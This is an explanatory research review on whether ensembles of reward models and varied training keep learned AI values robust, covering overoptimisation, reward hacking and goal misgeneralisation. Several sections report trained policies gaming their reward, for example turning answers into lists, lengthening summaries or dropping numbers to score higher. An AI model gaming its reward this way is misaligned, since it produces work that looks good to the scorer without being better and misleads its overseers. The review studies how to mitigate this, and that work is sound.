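# Whether ensembles and diverse training make learned values more robust

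## What does it mean for a learned value to be robust, and where can variety enter?

A learned value is whatever training has put into an AI system that steers its choices. Engineers show the system examples of good behaviour, or collect people's judgments of which outputs are better, and a training procedure adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) until its behaviour fits the data. The resulting value imperfectly matches what the engineers meant. A learned value is robust if it still favours what they meant under strong optimisation and in new situations, and brittle otherwise.

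People who must rely on a fallible judgment often ask for a second one. AI researchers have tried the same remedy on learned values for nearly a decade, introducing variety in quite different places. Whether it helps depends on how the values are learned and how they fail.

### Learning a value from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. From 900 comparisons collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which had no obvious scoring formula.

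Turning comparisons into scores takes a statistical model, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assigns each output a score r and makes the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise estimates how often one will beat the other. A reward model is a neural network that produces the score r, and training adjusts it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question leaves these probabilities unchanged. Such a shift is harmless with a single reward model,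 but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that it matters when taking the minimum or median of several, because each model's scores may have a different zero point.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a language model that had to follow almost any kind of instruction. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers first trained the model on these. The contractors then ranked four to nine of its outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so the preferences it learned from were not fully consistent. The researchers state that the procedure captures their own preferences and those of the contractors, not any broader notion of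 human values.

In the last step, the policy, the model whose behaviour is at stake, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the trained policy makes an answer than the starting model did, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers close to the sort that the reward model saw in training.

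Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use a reward model that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers often treated this expression as exact until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that it is an upper bound. The bound grows slowly, to about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

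Newer training methods change parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's critiques of its own outputs against written principles, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes. With either method, the policy still learns its standard from limited evidence.

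### Pushed too far, or taken somewhere new

Overoptimisation means raising a proxy score so far that true quality stops improving or declines. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they optimised summarising policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

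Human ratings are too expensive to trace such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller proxy reward models on those labels (3 million to 3 billion parameters), and optimised policies against the proxies. True quality rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

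best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the gain decays. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the policy is back to its starting quality and has improved only on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In their runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping and gave no more true quality for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

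Simple random noise in the proxy would not make true quality fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for luck, but when noise and quality vary equally, half of each point gained is real, so quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that leave the range the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence of this bias. When they had people improve summaries by shortening them, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, and the reward model only 63%.

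Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is limited because a gold reward model is not a person and labels can diverge from what people really want. Its main pattern has still held up. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria scored one by one and then combined. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

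More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the true gain that grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm fits very well. A plain logarithm fits almost as well in some runs, while much faster-growing functions fit badly. On their account, doubling how far a policy can safely drift requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. This is a good reason to look for sources of robustness other than more of the same data.

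A learned value can also fail without any extra pressure. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a delivery robot trained only in offices where the recipient sits by the window may navigate a new building skilfully but leave the parcel by the window, even though the recipient sits elsewhere. Unlike in overoptimisation, the training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that training a system on a reward does not guarantee that the system will pursue that reward rather than a proxy for it.

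### The common root

Both failures stem largely from underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different solutions that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which one it returns depends on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start.

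Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (1 divided by the number of days a person stays infectious). A disease with a transmission rate of 0.4 per day and ten infectious days grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with a rate of 0.8 and two infectious days. Early data can't distinguish the two diseases, but in the standard model the first peaks with about 40% of the population infected at once and the second with about 8%.

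Neural networks behave the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, all scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

Eisenstein and colleagues found the same in reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs (the initial training on a large body of text). The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. Yet on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Some of what the comparisons leave open depends on the underlying language model rather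 than on chance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) varied that model while holding the source and amount of preference data fixed, and found that the reward models still carried over biases from the language models they were built on.

Both failures can have the same cause. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned score as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, such as length. While the two rise and fall together in the training data, we cannot tell from comparisons how much of the weight is on the spurious feature. Strong optimisation separates them because it favours answers where the spurious feature is high. A new situation may also separate them, even without strong optimisation.

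Underspecification does not explain every failure. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong solution. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If it were retrained with fifty seeds, all fifty models should use the ink, since the ink does predict the label. Disagreement between separately trained models can therefore warn of a question the data leave open, but not of a structural failure, because the models will all agree on the wrong answer.

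### Five places to put variety

The simplest way to introduce variety is to combine several estimates of one standard. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues by default averaged three reward predictors, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. Similarly, a cook who distrusts the oven dial can average the readings of three thermometers. The method relies on there being one true temperature and on the thermometers' errors being separate. If all three hang beside the heating element, they will all read too high, and so will their average.

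Combining several different standards is a separate case, as when a restaurant guide scores food, hygiene and price. These scores aren't expected to agree, and adding them up does little to correct a mistaken hygiene score. The sum mainly determines how far good food can make up for poor hygiene. Rubrics also combine different standards, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) notes that their designer must know in advance which properties to reward. The medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* had to satisfy a list of criteria and still overoptimised them.

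Engineers can also train models separately and merge them afterwards, by averaging their parameters or by combining their scores, rankings or outputs. Averaging two bread recipes, one with 400 grams of flour and one with 500, gives a decent loaf, but averaging a bread recipe with a custard recipe gives neither bread nor custard. Success with merged parameters therefore depends partly on how compatible the models were, which isn't a concern when averaging the readings of several thermometers.

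Varied training situations add variety through the data, and may produce a single model with nothing to combine at the end. When a learner driver practises in rain, at night and on motorways, each new condition rules out some wrong lesson that dry roads in daylight had left open. An ensemble leaves those lessons open and tries to average over the results, so success with one approach is little evidence about the other. Varied training also has to include the conditions that matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that randomly varied training still produced wrong goals in simple grid worlds.

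Finally, a single agent may have several values. A shopkeeper may want to earn money, but her fondness for regular customers and dislike of lying restrain her when she has a chance to cheat. According to shard theory, training produces roughly this kind of mind, made up of many learned influences, or shards, that become active in different contexts. Experiments with several reward models can't show whether such a mind would be robust, because the reward models are outside the policy and training rewards the policy for any output they wrongly score highly. The shopkeeper's dislike of lying is part of the person who would have to look for a loophole, so it can affect whether she looks for one.

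## When does averaging several judges cancel their mistakes?

A judge is anything that scores answers, such as a reward model, a language model with grading instructions, or a person. The accuracy of several judges' average score depends on how large each judge's errors typically are and how much the judges' errors rise and fall together. Adding another judge that makes the same errors as the others won't correct them.

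### The error of an average

Suppose J judges score the same answers on a common scale. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error, and each judge's errors average zero over the answers. The variance of one judge's errors (their average square) is s². The average correlation between two judges' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The average score misses the true quality by (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_J)/J. Squaring the sum in brackets gives J terms such as e₁², which average s², and J(J − 1) products such as e₁e₂, which average rs². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the panel's error:

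v = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

The first part vanishes as the panel grows, while the second approaches rs², which no number of judges can remove. Independent judges would have a variance of s²/J, so we can express a correlated panel as an effective number of judges, the number of fully independent judges that would give the same error:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

For positive r, this number never exceeds 1/r. Five judges with r = 0.5 have an error variance of 0.6s² and are equivalent to about 1.67 independent judges. Ten are equivalent to about 1.82, and adding more never raises the number above 2.

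Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview clusters of similar people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such ceilings for information sources in general and found them very low. Language models have similar limits. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine were worth 2.18.

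The formula assumes that the judges are equally good. If they aren't, a plain average can be less accurate than the best judge alone. If one judge has an error variance of 1 and an independent second judge has a variance of 4, their average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce this to 0.8, but someone must first find out which judge is better.

### What a search does to the remaining error

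A small error variance is not enough for safety once a system selects for high scores. Suppose the system uses best-of-n selection, picking whichever of K candidates has the highest average score from the panel. Even if the panel's errors average zero over all candidates, the winner's average error will usually be positive, because being overrated helps a candidate win.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the expected overrating of the winner by

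√(2v log K)

The bound requires the panel's errors to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is one of K such exponentials, so it can't exceed their sum. Under the tail condition, each exponential averages at most exp(λ²v/2), so the sum averages at most K exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to it.

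If a judge scores every answer to a question too high by the same amount, the winner's score is inflated, but the same answer still wins. Only errors that differ between answers can make the search pick the wrong one.

The table shows this for 32 candidates. Its last two columns give the expected results for a simple case in which true quality and one judge's errors are unrelated, normally distributed, and equally variable. Quality is measured relative to the average candidate.

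| Panel | Effective judges | Bound on overrating | Expected overrating | Quality of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63s | 1.46s | 1.46s |
| Five judges, r = 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.04s | 0.98s | 1.64s |
| Unlimited judges, r = 0.5 | 2 | 1.86s | 0.85s | 1.69s |
| Five independent judges | 5 | 1.18s | 0.38s | 1.89s |

A perfect judge would find an answer of quality 2.07s, where 2.07 is the expected maximum of 32 standard normal draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general bound: for K draws, the expected maximum stays below √(2 log K) and approaches it as K grows. Five correlated judges cut the expected overrating by a third but raise the quality of the chosen answer by only 12%. An ensemble can therefore make scores much less inflated without making the selected answers much better.

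Because the same bound depends on v log K, a panel worth m independent judges can score K to the power m candidates before its bound reaches that of one judge scoring K. One judge with 32 candidates has the same bound as five judges at r = 0.5 with about 320, an unlimited number of judges at r = 0.5 with 1,024, or five independent judges with more than 33 million.

Training a policy is a harder case. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose later candidates, but only if, given everything the search has already found, the errors still average zero and have thin tails. Repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers on which the judges are badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimisation to this kind of drift.

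### Why agreement is weak evidence

Each judge's error is the panel's average error plus that judge's deviation from it. The deviations sum to zero, so averaging the scores removes them and leaves the average error. Disagreement, the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel mean, measures only the deviations, because the true quality and the average error cancel when we subtract the mean from each score. It therefore doesn't measure how much the panel overrates an answer.

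Afrin and Shihab give the expected disagreement among J judges as s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J, where s² is each judge's error variance and r is the correlation between their errors. This assumes the judges have no separate offsets on the question. The disagreement and the panel's error variance v add up to exactly s². A panel of five judges with r = 0.9 has a disagreement of 0.08s² and an error variance of 0.92s². For five independent judges, the figures are 0.8s² and 0.2s². Choosing the panel that agrees more would therefore mean choosing the one with 4.6 times the error variance.

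Agreement among judges is even less reassuring when an answer was chosen by searching for a high average score. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and a private part. At r = 0.5, the shared part accounts for half the variance of a single judge's error but 83% of the variance of a five-judge average (0.5 out of 0.6). The search therefore mainly finds answers with a large shared error. If all the errors are normally distributed, each judge's deviation from the average is unrelated to the average error, so the judges disagree no more about an overrated winner than about any other candidate.

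No cleverer calculation on the scores can solve this. Afrin and Shihab prove it by constructing two situations with identical scores. Let q be an answer's true quality and e_j the error of judge j, so that the judge's score is q + e_j. Now choose any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero, such as a bonus for long answers balanced by a deduction for short ones. Suppose the true quality were really q + h and every judge's error were really e_j − h. The scores would be

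(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

Every score is unchanged, and so is anything we could calculate from the scores. Yet the shared error has changed by h.

For example, if three judges give a short answer 5, 6 and 7 points and a long answer 7, 8 and 9, their averages of 6 and 8 may match the answers' true quality. But both answers may instead deserve 7, with all three judges favoring length. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and adding a hundred judges with the same bias wouldn't change that. Additional assumptions can help choose between them. For instance, a method called CARE models quality and the judges' shared biases as separate hidden variables, but its estimates depend on that model being right.

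### Adding an outside check

A verifier can check an answer against evidence, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. Subtracting the verified quality from each judge's score gives that judge's error, including any error it shares with the other judges.

If a check has its own error, with variance τ² and unrelated to the judges' errors, subtracting the check adds τ² to the panel's apparent error variance, just as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab simulated four judges with a true panel variance of 0.625. With one noisy check, the estimate rose to 1.626. With two checks whose errors were independent, they multiplied the panel's apparent errors against one check by those against the other. The checks' noise then averaged out, and the estimate was 0.623.

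Such checks are hard to find where no verifier exists. Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different model families as checks. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

Their most informative test used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with known answers. SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five reward models from three families scored the answers. Afrin and Shihab evaluated all 31 panels that can be formed from the five, reserving 120 problems for the final test. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), or on about three more of the 120 problems. It reduced overrating more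 clearly, by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139) on a scale where a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one 0.

No other way of combining the five scores, including taking the minimum, penalising disagreement and weighting the judges by their measured errors, clearly beat the plain average. The average selected a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, compared with about 37% for a perfect selector. The best single judge reached 7.5%, but its difference from the average was within the margin of error (−6.7 to 0.8 points).

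These results come from one task and a very weak generator. Only about 3% of SmolLM2's answers were correct, and most problems had no correct answer among the 32, so the comparisons of quality rest on few cases. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their measurements into a guaranteed limit on the panel's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was useless because the statistical safety margin was 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

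### Can we make the judges disagree?

If shared errors are the problem, we might train the judges to differ. A formula from 1994 seems to recommend it. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that for any single question with a numerical answer,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

where disagreement again means the members' average squared distance from their mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and three members guess 7, 10 and 16. Their mean is 11, so its squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 9, 0 and 36, which average 15, and their squared distances from the mean are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14. The formula gives 15 − 14 = 1.

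Since disagreement can't be negative, the ensemble is never worse than its average member, though it can be worse than its best one, as it is here. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this kind of identity beyond squared error, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to explain which language models contribute most to a team of forecasters. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that we should want the networks to disagree, as long as their individual errors don't grow. They also noted that disagreement can be measured without knowing the right answers, and that low disagreement doesn't imply low error.

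The proviso is hard to satisfy because disagreement and average error rise together. If two members both correctly answer 10, pushing them to 8 and 12 raises their disagreement by 4 and their average squared error by 4, so the ensemble's error doesn't change. With probabilities, the result can be worse. If two classifiers each give the correct answer a 99% chance, forcing one down to 79% lowers the average to 89%, and the other has little room to rise and make up the difference.

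Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect of encouraging or discouraging disagreement in 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four training methods. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the strongest encouragement lowered an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Most of the disagreement it created was on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. To create disagreement only where the members were wrong, a training method would already need a way to identify their mistakes.

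Large networks suffer more because more of their predictions are already confident and correct. Abe and colleagues found that networks predicting unbounded numbers can still benefit, since one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Reward models also produce unbounded scores, so the classifier results don't rule out such training for them. But *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that training members together can badly damage performance on new data, because the members can inflate their apparent diversity without becoming usefully different. For example, one member could add five points to every score while another subtracts five.

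Using different network designs created diversity without this direct drawback, but Abe and colleagues found the gains small compared with those from using better networks, even though the better networks agreed more. This is consistent with the variance formula, since v depends on s² as well as r. At r = 0.5, replacing one judge with five reduces the panel's typical error by about 23%, and a single judge with errors 23% smaller would do equally well.

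### When a few errors are enormous

The search bound assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, which is not true if errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, if errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, an extremely high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer with one huge error.

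Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can't reliably prevent this. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and without improving true quality. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that raised this rate to 0.5% would gain at least 5 points of average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.07. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 2,500.

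Best-of-n selection is less exposed, because it can't make any answer more than n times as probable as before, whereas the policy above made the extreme answers five million times as probable. But when errors have heavy tails, overrating still grows faster than the earlier bound allows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers errors whose chance of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ), with smaller θ meaning heavier tails. The expected largest of n errors then grows as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 32 to 1,024 candidates multiplies it by about 1.41 for normal errors (θ = 2), but by roughly 4 for θ = 0.5.

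Averaging also gives weaker protection when errors are independent but heavy-tailed, because a panel average that is far too high usually reflects one judge's wild score. If each judge's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, the chance for the average of five is about 5/(5t)³, or 1/(25t³). That is 25 times smaller than for one judge, but it still falls only as 1/t³. The median is much safer because three of the five judges must be wildly wrong at once, which has a chance of about 10/t⁹. Checking for disagreement also helps, since a single wild score stands out. Neither the median nor disagreement helps if the judges share the huge error.

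Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They concluded that heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. They suspect instead that the size of the errors depends on the quality of the answer.

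Such dependence can defeat a search even when every distribution is normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers that score higher on average than wrong ones but whose scores are less spread out. A small search then helps, but in a large one the highest score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

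n = exp(gap² / (2 × difference in spread²))

where the gap is the difference between the two average scores. With a gap of 1.5 and spreads of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 90 candidates. If averaging several judges reduced the difference in spread from 0.5 to 0.4 and left the gap alone, the crossover would move to about 1,100. A shared tendency to give some wrong answers very high scores would keep it where it was.

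Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that when a search picks the highest-scoring of 64 candidates, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A correlation measured over ordinary answers may therefore be a poor guide to the answers a search selects. The researchers tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. Using the worst affected reward model to choose among 32 candidates, instead of picking one at random, lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

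## Do ensembles of reward models stop a system from gaming its reward?

Ensembles of reward models usually reduce reward hacking, and in some simulations they have prevented it altogether. But they don't stop a policy from exploiting a flaw that all the members share.

To build an ensemble, engineers train several reward models for the same task, put their scores on a common scale, and combine the scores for each answer into one number. Best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning then uses this number in place of a single model's score.

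### From several scores to one reward

Engineers can build several reward models with the least compute by fine-tuning one pretrained language model repeatedly with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. Engineers can also give each model a different sample of the comparisons or start each one from a separately pretrained language model, which takes much more compute.

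The scores then need a common zero point, which the comparisons don't supply. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training objective that penalises the squared sum of the two answers' scores. If one reward model would score two answers 1 and 3 and another would score them 101 and 103, the term pushes both models towards −1 and 1, which keeps the two-point difference and removes the offset.

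Let r₁ to r_k be the scores that k reward models give to an answer, m their mean, and V their variance (the average squared distance from m). The usual rules for combining them are:

- mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- median: the middle score
- minimum: the lowest score
- mean minus variance: m − λV
- mean minus standard deviation: m − λ√V

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The table applies the rules to four invented answers, with λ = ½ for the variance and λ = 1 for the standard deviation. Bold marks the answer each rule selects.

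| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 6, 6, 5, 4 | **7.0** | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 4, 2 | 6.0 | **8** | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 | 6.4 | 7 | 4 | **5.7** | **5.2** |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | **5** | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A has the highest mean because of a single very high score. The median ignores the two low scores for B, and the minimum selects D, which no model rates highly. The minimum and the two penalties are pessimistic rules, meaning disagreement lowers the result. The minimum overrates an answer only if every member does, but a single score that is too low can rule out a good answer.

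The variance penalty also depends on the units. If every score in the table doubled, the variances would quadruple, and C would get 9.9 points and D would get 10. The choices under the other rules would not change.

### An early warning about disagreement

Penalising disagreement makes sense only if reward models disagree more where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, as a way to decide which comparisons to pay people to label. They copied a language model with 417 million parameters several times, gave each copy a new final layer, and trained each on its own random half of the comparisons between summaries. If the models disagree more where they are wrong, labels for the pairs they disagree about should improve them more than labels for random pairs, but this didn't happen with a budget of 4,096 labels.

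Gleave and Irving then replaced the human labels with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them exact preference probabilities, so they could compare each ensemble's error with its members' disagreement. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that more disagreement always went with more error. Christiano and colleagues had used ensembles in a similar way on simulated robots and Atari games, and the ensembles improved learning in about three quarters of the tasks. But they had trained their networks from scratch. Gleave and Irving suspected that members fine-tuned from one language model are too similar, and suggested pretraining several smaller models instead.

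Their test used ordinary summaries. It left open whether disagreement would be more useful on the strange answers that strong optimisation finds.

### A simulation in which ensembles worked

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the design of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. The policy wrote pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. To imitate disagreement among human labellers, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in one version of the data. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

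Best-of-n selection chose from up to 12,500 answers per instruction. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models finished with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. It is hard to translate a percentage gain in reward score into better answers, but the curves clearly showed no overoptimisation when the ensemble used its minimum score or a variance penalty. Ensembles that used the mean score did overoptimise with noisy labels.

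Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test, using reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final quality.

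With noisy labels, the variance among the five members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the mean minus a variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting answers that only some members overrated, which a pessimistic rule is meant to prevent. Four members worked noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. The gains persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

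### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and built 25 reward models at each size from the results. The pretraining runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. The researchers could therefore compare ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

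One task, TL;DR, was to summarise Reddit posts. The ensemble chose the best of up to 64 summaries, and a reward model larger than any in the ensemble compared that choice with a summary from the starting policy. When the largest reward models were used and their scores averaged, the chosen summary won 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for single reward models. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

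These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion. When one reward model was used to choose a summary, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too, while those from different runs scored it clearly lower.

Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to score systems trained with reinforcement learning. The score fell most often when they trained on a single reward model, and less often when they used an ensemble. With ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, it fell only when the members were of the smallest size. However, the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the members. Evaluations with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those data, showed more reward hacking.

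The researchers then examined the policies' outputs. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policies' answers were lists. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did their overlap with the original post. In a third task, the reward measured whether a summary was consistent with a news article, and the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong. Policies trained on individual reward models changed in the same ways, so combining the models gave little protection.

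Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close calls similar to their training data, but underestimate it far from those data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Suppose that longer answers are slightly better in the training data, and that five reward models learn to give 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per hundred words. At 1,000 words their scores range from 8 to 12. They disagree more than they did at 100 words, but even the lowest score is ten times what it was. The minimum score rises without limit as answers get longer, and so does the mean minus one standard deviation. The mean minus half the variance stops rising only at 5,000 words.

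### Why the two verdicts differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. Both found that ensembles work better than single reward models, but they disagree about how much of the problem remains.

The results differ partly because the experiments could detect different things. In the simulation, the gold model defines quality, so if it overvalues long answers, the experiment counts added length as a real improvement rather than a hack. The simulated noise was also unusually easy for ensembles to handle. It came from randomly flipping labels, so it lacked the patterns found in human preferences, which all five reward models could have learned and extended to new answers.

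Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each KL weight, roughly until it stopped improving on the ensemble's score, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during a run. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from the starting model.

The evidence for ensembles is stronger than the evidence for any particular pessimistic rule. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school math problems, no rule clearly chose better answers than the mean did. Two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the disagreement penalty, inflated the chosen answer's score more than the mean did.

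### Cheaper members

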